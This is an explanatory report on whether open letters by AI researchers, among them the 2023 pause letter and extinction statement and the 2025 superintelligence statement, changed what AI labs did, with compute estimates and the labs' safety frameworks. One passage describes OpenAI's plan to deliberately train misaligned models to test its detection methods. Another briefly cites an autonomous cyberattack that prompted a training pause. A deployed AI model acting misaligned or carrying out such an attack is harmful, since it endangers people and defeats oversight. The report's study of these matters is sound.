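# Open letters by AI researchers and whether they change what AI labs do

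## What did the three statements ask for, and what would count as an effect?

Open letters about artificial intelligence (AI) are short public statements that an organisation drafts and then invites researchers, executives and anyone else to sign. Three of them concern the companies at the front of the field. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, called for a halt of at least six months to the training of the most powerful systems. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the extinction statement, said in one sentence that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Both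 organisers are non-profits that campaign on large-scale risks from technology. More than 31,000 people have signed the pause letter and, by the institute's count, more than 134,000 have signed the superintelligence statement.

People in the field use "labs" to mean the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Judging whether the statements changed anything at these labs requires knowing what the signers wanted a lab to do and what evidence would show that a lab did it because they asked.

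### Training, deployment and agents

A lab makes several decisions about a model, and a letter may concern only one of them. The lab starts with a training run, which keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months while the model's internal numbers are adjusted to fit its training data. Engineers measure the size of a run by its compute, the number of calculations it takes. The lab has to commit to the run well before it starts, because chips and electricity take a long time to arrange.

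Deployment, which means making the finished model available to customers, the public or the lab's own staff, is a separate choice. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability until the safeguards are sufficient, but it must have safeguards in place during development only if the model reaches the higher "Critical" level. The company can therefore judge a model too dangerous to release and still keep training it. OpenAI began to rewrite this framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* also distinguishes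 continued development, internal use and deployment.

Turning a model into an agent, which pursues a task over many steps by itself, is separate from training it. Engineers wrap the model in a program that gives it a goal, carries out each action the model proposes (such as opening a web page or running code), feeds back the result and repeats the cycle. The model itself need not change. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, partly because a better program can later get more out of the same model. Product teams and outside companies that rent the model can build an agent months after the training run has ended.

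### Letters, declarations and pledges

Philosophers of language separate what a sentence is about from what the speaker does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which an employer might mean as a forecast or as an order. John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* looks for criteria that distinguish a report from a prediction or a promise. For open letters, the useful criterion is who has to act afterwards. If scientists write that a pause in training would be wise, they state a belief, and nobody has to act. If they write that labs should pause, they make a request, and the labs have to act. If a lab's managers write that they will pause, they make a pledge, which they can break.

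Signers of the Future of Life Institute's one-page *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) state their belief that no machine should decide to take a human life, call on governments to pass laws, and promise to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trade or use of such weapons. Google DeepMind signed as a company, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed in his own name. In its announcement, the Future of Life Institute (2018) presented the pledge as "concrete action" after years in which AI leaders had only voiced concerns.

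The institute therefore knew how to write a pledge when it drafted the pause letter, but it wrote a request instead. A request made sense because most of the people who signed in 2023 did not train large models and so could not promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the addressees as "a very small pool of actors".

### The three texts side by side

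| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| What the signers ask for | A stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Treatment of extinction risk from AI as a global priority | A prohibition on developing superintelligence |
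| Of whom | All AI labs, and governments if a pause does not come quickly | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| For how long | At least six months, starting at once | No term | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Who must verify it | No named body, though the pause must be "verifiable" | Nobody | Nobody |
| What the signers promise to do themselves | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

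Only the pause letter specifies what labs should do and when. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time, and a pause that began immediately would have run until late September 2023. An observer with access to a lab's computing records could have told whether the lab had complied, but this was harder without that access. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, the letter does not explain how a pause would be verified, and it sets no numerical threshold for "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's FAQ proposed measuring power by compute and pausing every training run above some threshold, but OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

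The request was also narrower than its reputation suggests. The institute's FAQ limits it to training and excludes systems already on the market. A lab could have complied fully while selling GPT-4 to millions of people and turning it into an agent. The letter's broader requests include new regulators, public funding for safety research, and shared safety protocols audited by outside experts, but none of these has a deadline.

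The extinction statement is a declaration of belief that includes a recommendation: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It's hard to think of anything a lab could do that would plainly breach this. A company can agree that extinction risk deserves priority and still train a larger model, perhaps because it thinks careful people should build advanced AI first. The center's stated aims were modest. It wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge, so that experts who worry about the worst risks would also know that many others do. By that measure, the statement could succeed without changing any lab's training plans.

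The statement is relevant to lab conduct because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader of Meta. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and nobody undertook to check anything else. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on the evaluation of generative AI, reports that Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that some of the main signers of the 2023 letters ran the companies and could have enacted a pause themselves. Her complaint applies most strongly to this statement, because the chief executives who signed it didn't need to persuade a lab of anything.

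The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition that would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and under control, along with "strong public buy-in". It names no government, treaty body or company to impose the prohibition, and nobody to judge when scientists agree. Sources also describe the demand differently. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), which dates the launch to 22 October, uses "ban" in its headline, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter used "moratorium". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) is the institute's launch release under a later date. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signer, as saying that the proposal is neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for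 adequate safety measures.

This vagueness makes an effect harder to trace. Many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence, so the statement could mean that they should stop work they are already doing. It could also exclude every present training run, since no present model is superintelligent. The definition doesn't help much, since the statement's preamble refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks and the press release to "most". The policy writer Dean Ball objected at the time that the text didn't explain how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can come first and motivate people to work out the details. That is a reasonable defence of the statement as politics, but it still gives labs nothing definite to comply with.

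### How to recognise an effect

We can't observe what AI labs would have done in 2023 without the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, most of them early signers, received replies from 37 and spoke to 21. One of the 21, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter had given companies some cover for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down, but conceded that "it's impossible to know whether they would've rushed even faster" without the letter.

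Historians of single events have the same problem. Political scientists address it with process tracing, which means searching within one case for evidence that bears on rival explanations. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence by what it can prove. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain plausible, but passing doesn't confirm it. Passing a "smoking-gun test" strongly supports an explanation, while failing does little to rule it out, because a correct explanation may not leave such evidence. Four tests of this kind suit the question of whether a letter changed what a lab did.

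A letter can have caused a lab's decision only if the lab's leaders knew of the letter before they decided. They may have known before it was published, because the institute had approached hundreds of people weeks in advance. Even when a decision came after they knew, the timing is very weak evidence that the letter caused it, because labs announce something every week.

The closest thing to conclusive evidence would be a written statement from a lab's managers that they postponed a training run because of a letter. This would be stronger evidence in an internal memo than in a press release, where a company may gain from looking responsive. A letter may have had an effect even if the lab never mentions it, since companies rarely credit their critics, but the case is weaker if the lab gives a different reason. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)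 reported one real slowdown. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited a security incident and early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Anyone crediting a letter with that pause would have to show why those reasons don't fully account for it.

Then there is cost. The decision must have taken from the lab something it would otherwise have kept: time, revenue, staff, computing power. A promise not to train a model that the lab had no plans to train costs nothing and changes nothing. Outsiders can sometimes put a figure on the sacrifice, as when Constantin gave the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring in 2026 as about 20% of compute. (What a costless signature reveals about the signer is a separate question.)

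The last test is whether another cause explains the decision as well as the letter does. Chip shortages, a rival's launch, a security scare, a new law and technical failure can all delay a model. Any of these can also act together with a letter, so finding one doesn't prove that the letter had no effect. But if the other cause would have produced the same decision on the same date by itself, the decision doesn't count as an effect of the letter.

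In an invented example, a thousand scientists publish a letter on 1 March calling for a pause. On 20 March, a lab announces that a training run due in April will start in July, and its chief executive tells a reporter that she takes the scientists' concerns seriously. The timing fits, and her remark sounds like a reason, though she has not said that the letter caused the delay. Three months without a new model will also cost the lab a good deal of money. Then it emerges that the lab's supplier had written in February to say that the chips would arrive at the end of June, and the run starts in the first week of July. The chip shortage explains both the delay and its length. The lab would have lost those three months anyway, so the decision also fails the cost test, and the letter had no detectable effect.

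If the chips instead arrived at the end of June and the lab left them idle until October, with the board citing the letter in its minutes, the shortage would explain only the wait until July. One could fairly attribute the next three months to the scientists.

These tests detect only changes that leave evidence. As Reiner points out, they would miss a lab that had planned to speed up and privately decided not to, because outsiders see few board minutes. Finding no effect is therefore weaker evidence than finding a documented delay, though it is stronger when a lab publicly continues doing exactly what the signers asked it to stop.

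A letter may also affect a lab indirectly, through government. Baron and Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* distinguishes private politics, in which activists press a company directly, from public politics, in which they work through legislatures, agencies and courts. Some signers of the pause letter had public politics in mind from the start. Almost none of those who answered Struckman and Kupiec had much hope of a six-month pause, and the roboticist Alan Winfield told them, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Showing an indirect effect requires evidence that the letter influenced public opinion or a legislator, that this influence led to a law, and that the law changed something the lab does.

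The two routes can overlap. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of activists, companies and regulators, covers companies that regulate themselves to head off outside pressure. A lab might likewise tighten its own rules because it expects a law that a letter has made more likely. The pressure would then come through the legislature, even though the change would look like a direct response to the letter because no law had passed. If the bill failed, the lab would have much less reason to keep the new rules.

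## Did any lab stop training after the 2023 pause letter?

No lab has said that it stopped or postponed a training run because of the pause letter. Google was openly training its next model seven weeks after the letter's date. OpenAI is harder to judge because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company was not training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to start in the next six months, which is roughly what the signers wanted. But OpenAI had already gone more than half a year without such a run when the letter came out, and Altman told senators that he saw no reason not to train a new model.

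### The leak, the false names and the signature counts

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI non-profits. The institute says the other signers first learned of the text when it asked them to sign. The letter was meant to be under embargo while the early signatures came in, but somebody shared it on social media before the institute was ready, and people added the names of others who had not signed, some of them maliciously. On 31 March the institute's staff said that they had improved their process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine, but they gave no such assurance about the rest.

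The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but most of the world heard of it a week later. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he signed. Stein-Perlman posted the full text to the Effective Altruism Forum the same day in *FLI open letter* (2023). Commenters there complained about unverified signatures, though one noted that the form now checked email addresses. Six months from the printed date is 22 September 2023, and counting from 29 March instead would not change the answer for any lab discussed here.

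Sources disagree on how many people signed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a signer, told a Senate committee in mid-May that there were about 27,000. Struckman and Kupiec, writing that spring, gave more than 50,000, which is probably a count of submitted forms before anyone had checked them. The institute's own page at one time showed about 33,700 but showed 31,810 by August 2026, presumably because the institute had deleted names that turned out to be false or duplicated. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not appear among the signers, though the institute reported within days that more than 1,800 other chief executives had signed.

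### A sentence borrowed from OpenAI

The signers took one of their best arguments from OpenAI. In a statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with the best humans at almost any task, the company had written that "at some point" it might become important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute". The Future of Life Institute quoted this in the letter and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

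OpenAI could hardly reject the principle, since it had proposed it, but it could still dispute the timing and the size of the step. A company could sincerely favour slower growth and still refuse to stop training. OpenAI had written about slowing growth under an agreement between developers, whereas the signers wanted a six-month halt to all training beyond GPT-4's level.

The signers wanted the pause to be public and to "include all key actors". That condition made sense because a lab that paused alone would mostly have helped its competitors, but it also let every lab wait for the others. No government imposed the fallback moratorium in the next six months. The labs were to use that time to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute admitted within days that the coordination involved would take longer than six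 months.

### What Google, Anthropic and xAI were doing

At its developer conference in May 2023, Google launched a language model called PaLM 2 and announced its successor, Gemini. Google (2023) did not mention a pause and said that Gemini, its "next-generation foundation model", was "still in training". Early results showed abilities that the company had not seen in its previous models. Google had also just merged its two main research groups into Google DeepMind, which would use the company's computing power to build more capable systems.

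The institute had suggested using compute to judge whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4", but neither OpenAI nor Google published the fígures needed to compare GPT-4 with Gemini, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI models, bases its estimates on what is known about a lab's chips and the length of the training run, or on the model's test scores when it lacks that information. Its estimates for GPT-4 and some of the large models that followed are below, in trillions of trillions of calculations.

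| Model | Lab | Launched | Estimated training compute | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 22 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 16 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 38 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 64 | 3 |
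| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 460 | 22 |

Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, is estimated to have used more than twice as much training compute as GPT-4. But Epoch AI considers even the most certain figures in its database accurate only to within a factor of three, and it labels the estimates for both models "low-precision". With a threefold margin, GPT-4 could have taken from 7 to 63 trillion trillion calculations and Gemini Ultra from 17 to 150 trillion trillion. Google probably used more compute than OpenAI had, but the estimates can't prove it because these ranges overlap a good deal.

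Google trained several sizes of Gemini, and its May announcement doesn't specify which was then in training. *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's data table, dates Gemini Ultra to 6 December 2023. Outside analysts have guessed that Google used about 57,000 of its own chips, each capable of 275 trillion calculations per second. At 40% of that speed, which is typical, Google would have needed roughly three months to reach 50 trillion trillion calculations. If it had started on 22 September, when the six months ended, it would still have been training on the day it presented the finished model. On these assumptions, at least part of the run fell within the six months.

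Google therefore did the kind of training that the signers had asked labs to pause, unless its largest model was smaller than GPT-4, which is unlikely. There is no evidence this direct for any other lab.

Two weeks after the date on the letter, AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarised an Anthropic investor presentation obtained by the news site TechCrunch. Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and planned to build a model called "Claude-Next" within 18 months. The model would be ten times more powerful than the AI of the day and cost a billion dollars. Anthropic also warned investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, a belief that would have given it a strong reason not to pause voluntarily.

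However, the plan doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude-Next, and the model may not have exceeded the letter's limit, which was GPT-4. Anthropic expected the training to take roughly 10 trillion trillion calculations, about half of what Epoch AI now estimates for GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, also appears to have used slightly less computation than GPT-4. Anthropic could therefore have carried out its plan in full and without delay while staying within the letter's terms. Nothing public suggests that it trained a larger model than GPT-4 in those months, or that it held one back.

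Elon Musk, the most famous person to sign, founded an AI company on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, according to a Nevada business filing cited in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. When the company made its public debut in July, Fortune (2023) recounted that by April Musk was reportedly looking for investors and had bought thousands of Nvidia processors. The company's adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in May.

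The episode came up again in 2026, when Musk faced OpenAI's lawyer in court. In a live report from the trial, *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*, Robertson (2026) wrote that Musk had signed the letter shortly before incorporating xAI. According to the Nevada filing, however, the company already existed when the letter came out, which is more awkward for Musk.

As far as anyone can tell, Musk did not break the letter's terms. The signers had not asked anyone to stop founding companies or buying chips, and his lab, only a few months old, had no model near GPT-4's level to pause. But a six-month halt would have held back his competitors while he hired staff and set up his hardware. At the time, in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, Will Aldred quoted a Forbes article suggesting that Musk wanted to slow OpenAI down and that his foundation was the institute's main funder. Aldred,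 who had signed the letter and thought it did more good than harm, estimated that this explained perhaps 20% of why the letter existed.

xAI did not stay small. Its Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 100 trillion trillion calculations. A signer of the pause letter thus became the first to train a model about twenty times the size of the one he had wanted everyone to stop at.

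(Epoch AI's list includes only models that companies have disclosed. If a lab started a very large run in the summer of 2023 and abandoned it, the list would not show it.)

### Why OpenAI had no GPT-5 in training

Altman first responded to the letter in detail in April 2023, speaking by video to an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He added that an earlier draft had wrongly described OpenAI as training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said.

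A month later, at a U.S. Senate hearing on 16 May, Altman gave a more definite answer. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause development for six months or longer, and Altman replied that OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to in the next six months (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). Those six months ran until mid-November, almost two months after the pause requested in the letter would have ended.

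OpenAI had gone about half a year without starting GPT-5 before the letter was published, so the letter can't be why it began to wait. Altman testified that OpenAI had spent "well over 6 months" testing GPT-4 after it finished training. Since GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023, its training must have ended by about September 2022.

OpenAI may have put off a training run that it would have started in the summer, but Altman mentioned no such delay when he testified to senators. He told Hawley that the letter's frame was wrong, and that models should have to pass a set of audits and safety standards before training, "not a calendar-clock pause". He asked what the labs would do after stopping for six months, and whether they would then stop for another six. He expected that OpenAI would one day need to pause because it had found something it did not understand, but said it had seen nothing of the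 kind so far. It is also hard to find anything that the company gave up, since it had no run to cancel.

Altman's remarks that spring suggest other explanations for the gap, though he did not offer them as reasons for holding back GPT-5. One is that OpenAI was short of GPUs, the chips that both train models and run them for customers. "We're so short on GPUs, the less people use our products, the better," Altman said at the hearing. He was explaining why OpenAI did not want children to spend excessive time on ChatGPT, so the remark is not direct evidence about GPT-5. But the chips serving ChatGPT's many customers could not be used for training at the same time.

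The company was also busy with its existing model. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) has Altman saying that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues of their own, which the letter left out. (Among them were tools that let the model act outside the chat window.)

Altman may also have doubted that a much larger model was worth building. He said in April 2023 that the era of "giant, giant models" was coming to an end and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). The company's later record fits this fairly well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-4.5 arrived almost two years after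 GPT-4 and took only about three times as much compute, and many people found it disappointing. GPT-5 broke entirely with the pattern of hundredfold increases.

The letter asked for a six-month pause, which would have ended in September 2023, so it does not explain why OpenAI released no model several times larger than GPT-4 until February 2025. Limited chip supply, a focus on products and doubts about the benefits of larger models could all have lasted that long. Public evidence isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

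Altman's phrase "what will be GPT-5" leaves out any other model that OpenAI may have been training. OpenAI may well have trained GPT-4 Turbo, which it launched in November 2023, during the six months. The model's estimated compute is far too close to GPT-4's to tell whether it was above the signers' limit.

The letter got OpenAI to disclose its schedule, which is far less than getting OpenAI to change it. The people who drafted the letter, like many others, had believed that GPT-5 was already in training. Altman corrected them in public and then told Congress his plans for the next six months. He might never have done so without the letter.

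### Objections to the six-month demand

Some critics thought the pause was the wrong thing to ask for. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in their newsletter that the letter favoured speculative dangers over existing harms. For instance, the signers worried about machines flooding the world with propaganda, when users were already relying on chatbots that got facts wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that AI was poorly suited to the kind of containment that works for nuclear material, and that attempting it would benefit the companies the signers wanted to restrain.

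A second group had a personal grievance because the letter cited their work. Its first footnote, which supports the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks, begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others. The paper discusses the environmental costs and biases of large language models and warns against mistaking fluent text for understanding. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds fed the hype they had criticised. They argued that the harm came from companies that deploy today's systems, and that regulators should demand transparency from those companies and protect the workers they exploit.

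The institute's staff replied that they cared about both kinds of harm. They listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among their concerns and pointed to their support for European AI legislation. On hype, they said they assumed AGI was possible and might come sooner than many expected, but conceded, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

The charge of hype looks weaker now that models are much more capable than GPT-4. The objection about present harms is stronger, because the pause covered only training. Even if every lab had complied, the chatbots that worried Bender and Gebru would have stayed in use. Marcus, who had signed the letter, moved towards the critics on this point. He told the senators that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he would rather hold back products from a hundred million users until somebody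 outside the company had reviewed them.

Others worried about foreign rivals. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate hearing, said that adversaries were "moving ahead" and that the world would not wait. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who had signed the letter, had already argued against this view in the thread under Stein-Perlman's post. He wrote that the United States was probably years ahead, and that Americans had used the same excuse to build the hydrogen bomb when no other country was close. The institute's response to the concern was that six months is too short for anyone to catch up.

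That may be so, but the institute also admitted that the safety work would take longer than six months. A pause short enough to be harmless would have ended before the labs finished that work. They would then have had to extend it, and the reassurance about rivals would no longer have applied. Altman's question about what happens after six months was fair, and the letter does not answer it.

### What the organisers concluded

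The day before the six months were up, Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute and organised the letter, said he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4 (The Guardian, 2023). He said many executives had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom", and that "no company can pause alone". He still considered the letter a success because politicians had started to take the risks seriously.

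Tegmark probably didn't lower his expectations after the fact. His institute had called a pause by the racing companies its "central hope" in March, but people can hope for things they don't expect. The early signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring were just as doubtful, and one of them, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, already blamed the labs' lack of trust in one another.

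The race between labs explains Google's behaviour well enough, but OpenAI's less well. In May 2023, OpenAI had the leading model and no plans to train the next one for six months. If Altman had wanted a pause and feared only his competitors, he could have offered those months as a public pause, giving up almost nothing, and challenged Google to match it. Whatever executives said to Tegmark in private, Altman was the one who could most easily have acted on it, and he told the Senate that a pause was the wrong idea.

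By September Tegmark's demand had also changed slightly. He no longer specified how long the pause should last, and told The Guardian that models more powerful than the existing ones should wait "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards". Agreeing on the standards, he said, would bring about the pause. This brought him closer to Altman, who had asked for standards that a model must meet before training. But Tegmark wanted labs to stop until the standards existed, while Altman intended to continue until he found a reason to stop.

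A year after the letter, the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up", with vast investments in the infrastructure for larger models. He complained that even the more careful companies kept experimenting until a model was plainly dangerous and only then thought about a pause. He now looked to lawmakers to impose safety on them.

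Aguirre was right that nobody had paused. Whether the labs had sped up depends on the measure. They were spending more, but the largest model they had disclosed by March 2024, Gemini Ultra, was perhaps two and a half times as large as GPT-4, a small step compared with earlier generations. The money was going into data centres and chips, which take a year or two to yield a bigger model. One such model, Grok-3, came out eleven months after Aguirre wrote.

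## What did lab leaders do after signing the 2023 extinction statement?

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, but two months later all three signed the extinction statement. Over the following year OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, and the three companies made commitments to the White House, helped to found an industry body and published rules for handling dangerous models. As far as the public record shows, the statement did not cause any of these steps, and none of them delayed a model. Anthropic made the promise closest to a pause, but withdrew it in February 2026.

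### Why the statement is one sentence long

The Center for AI Safety published the sentence with a preamble more than twice as long, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted. In it, the center explained that many people were discussing the risks of AI but still found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The organisers wrote in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice publicly without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

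The extinction statement was a single sentence, and anything longer would have given somebody a reason not to sign. Critics had already criticized the pause letter's examples, its first footnote and the six-month pause it proposed. Two weeks before the statement came out, Altman had told senators that a pause was the wrong idea, but he could sign a sentence that did not mention one. The Center for AI Safety later said that the pause letter called for a specific policy, while its own statement was an attempt to establish a consensus about the risks.

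Other senior leaders signed the statement alongside the three labs' chief executives. At OpenAI, they included chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, chief technology officer Mira Murati, and co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim also signed, as did Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These people could have delayed a training run without persuading anyone outside their companies. They knew of the statement because they signed it, so the remaining tests are stated reasons, cost and other causes.

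### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the statement, OpenAI announced a new team for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to solve the problem for AI much smarter than humans. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

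The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use a lot of computing power to scale up its work. To train it, the researchers would use other AI systems to help judge answers too difficult for people to check. They would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether their tests detected them.

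Sutskever and Leike warned that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction", but they did not mention the statement Sutskever had just signed. Much of the programme was also older than the statement. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike already led an alignment team at OpenAI, and training AI to do alignment research was already one of its three main approaches. Most of that team moved into the new one. OpenAI added a deadline, its chief scientist and the promise of compute.

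Giving up the compute would have been a real sacrifice for a company short of chips, but OpenAI never defined the amount. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that staff did not know whether OpenAI meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the last year.

The promise also covered only compute "secured to date", meaning what OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year at that point and doubled its supply annually (both figures are invented), it would have 800 by the fourth year. A team that received 20 units every year would then have 2.5% of the company's compute, and a team that received 5 would have about 0.6%. OpenAI could therefore have met the literal terms of its promise while giving the team a very small share of its compute.

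OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team anything close to the promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, according to half a dozen sources who spoke to Fortune. They said the team had to rely on an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into a planned four-year project. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o during those ten months, and there is no sign that the team's work delayed either model.

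### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have new models tested internally and externally before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their models from theft. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, publish what their models could and couldn't do, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market.

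None of the commitments required a company to stop training, and the companies were already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, had tested GPT-4 before releasing it. The commitments also didn't set a level of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model, so a lab could run the tests, publish worrying results and release the model anyway.

The White House is more likely than the extinction statement to have prompted the companies' commitments. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May, almost four weeks before the statement came out. Meta also made the same commitments as the companies whose leaders had signed the statement, though none of its own leaders had.

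Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after promising the White House that they would establish or join such an industry body. Its purpose was to support safety research, share good practice and exchange information with governments. Executives of all four companies had signed the extinction statement, but the forum may have resulted from the White House promise instead. It couldn't order a member to delay a model. In October its founders and several philanthropists put a little over $10 million into a fund for safety research, about 1% of what Anthropic had told investors it would spend on a single future model.

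### The first safety frameworks

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first safety framework, meaning a lab's public policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic sorted models into levels, with safeguards for each level. If a model could, for example, help people with little training make biological weapons, the company would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't meet the requirements in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

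Anthropic's pledge was demanding. The signers of the pause letter had asked every lab to stop on the same day for six months, whereas Anthropic promised to stop on its own, at a point that depended on its test results, until the safeguards were ready. Altman had told the Senate that he preferred a similar approach to a "calendar-clock pause".

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded models' risk from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and the ability to act autonomously. Under the framework, OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would keep developing only those that scored high or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels" and committed the company to testing models often enough to notice when one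 was approaching a level.

Anthropic (2026) did not mention the extinction statement when it looked back on why it wrote its policy. It gave four other reasons. It wanted to force its own staff to treat safeguards as requirements, push competitors into a "race to the top", build agreement about when models become dangerous, and prepare for safeguards that no company could manage without governments. The third reason resembles the statement's purpose, but Anthropic meant to build that agreement with its own test results.

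Governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked the leading labs to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind's framework appeared days before a second summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed there to test their models for severe risks and limit those risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the evaluation non-profit METR. In a later edition, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, again including Meta.

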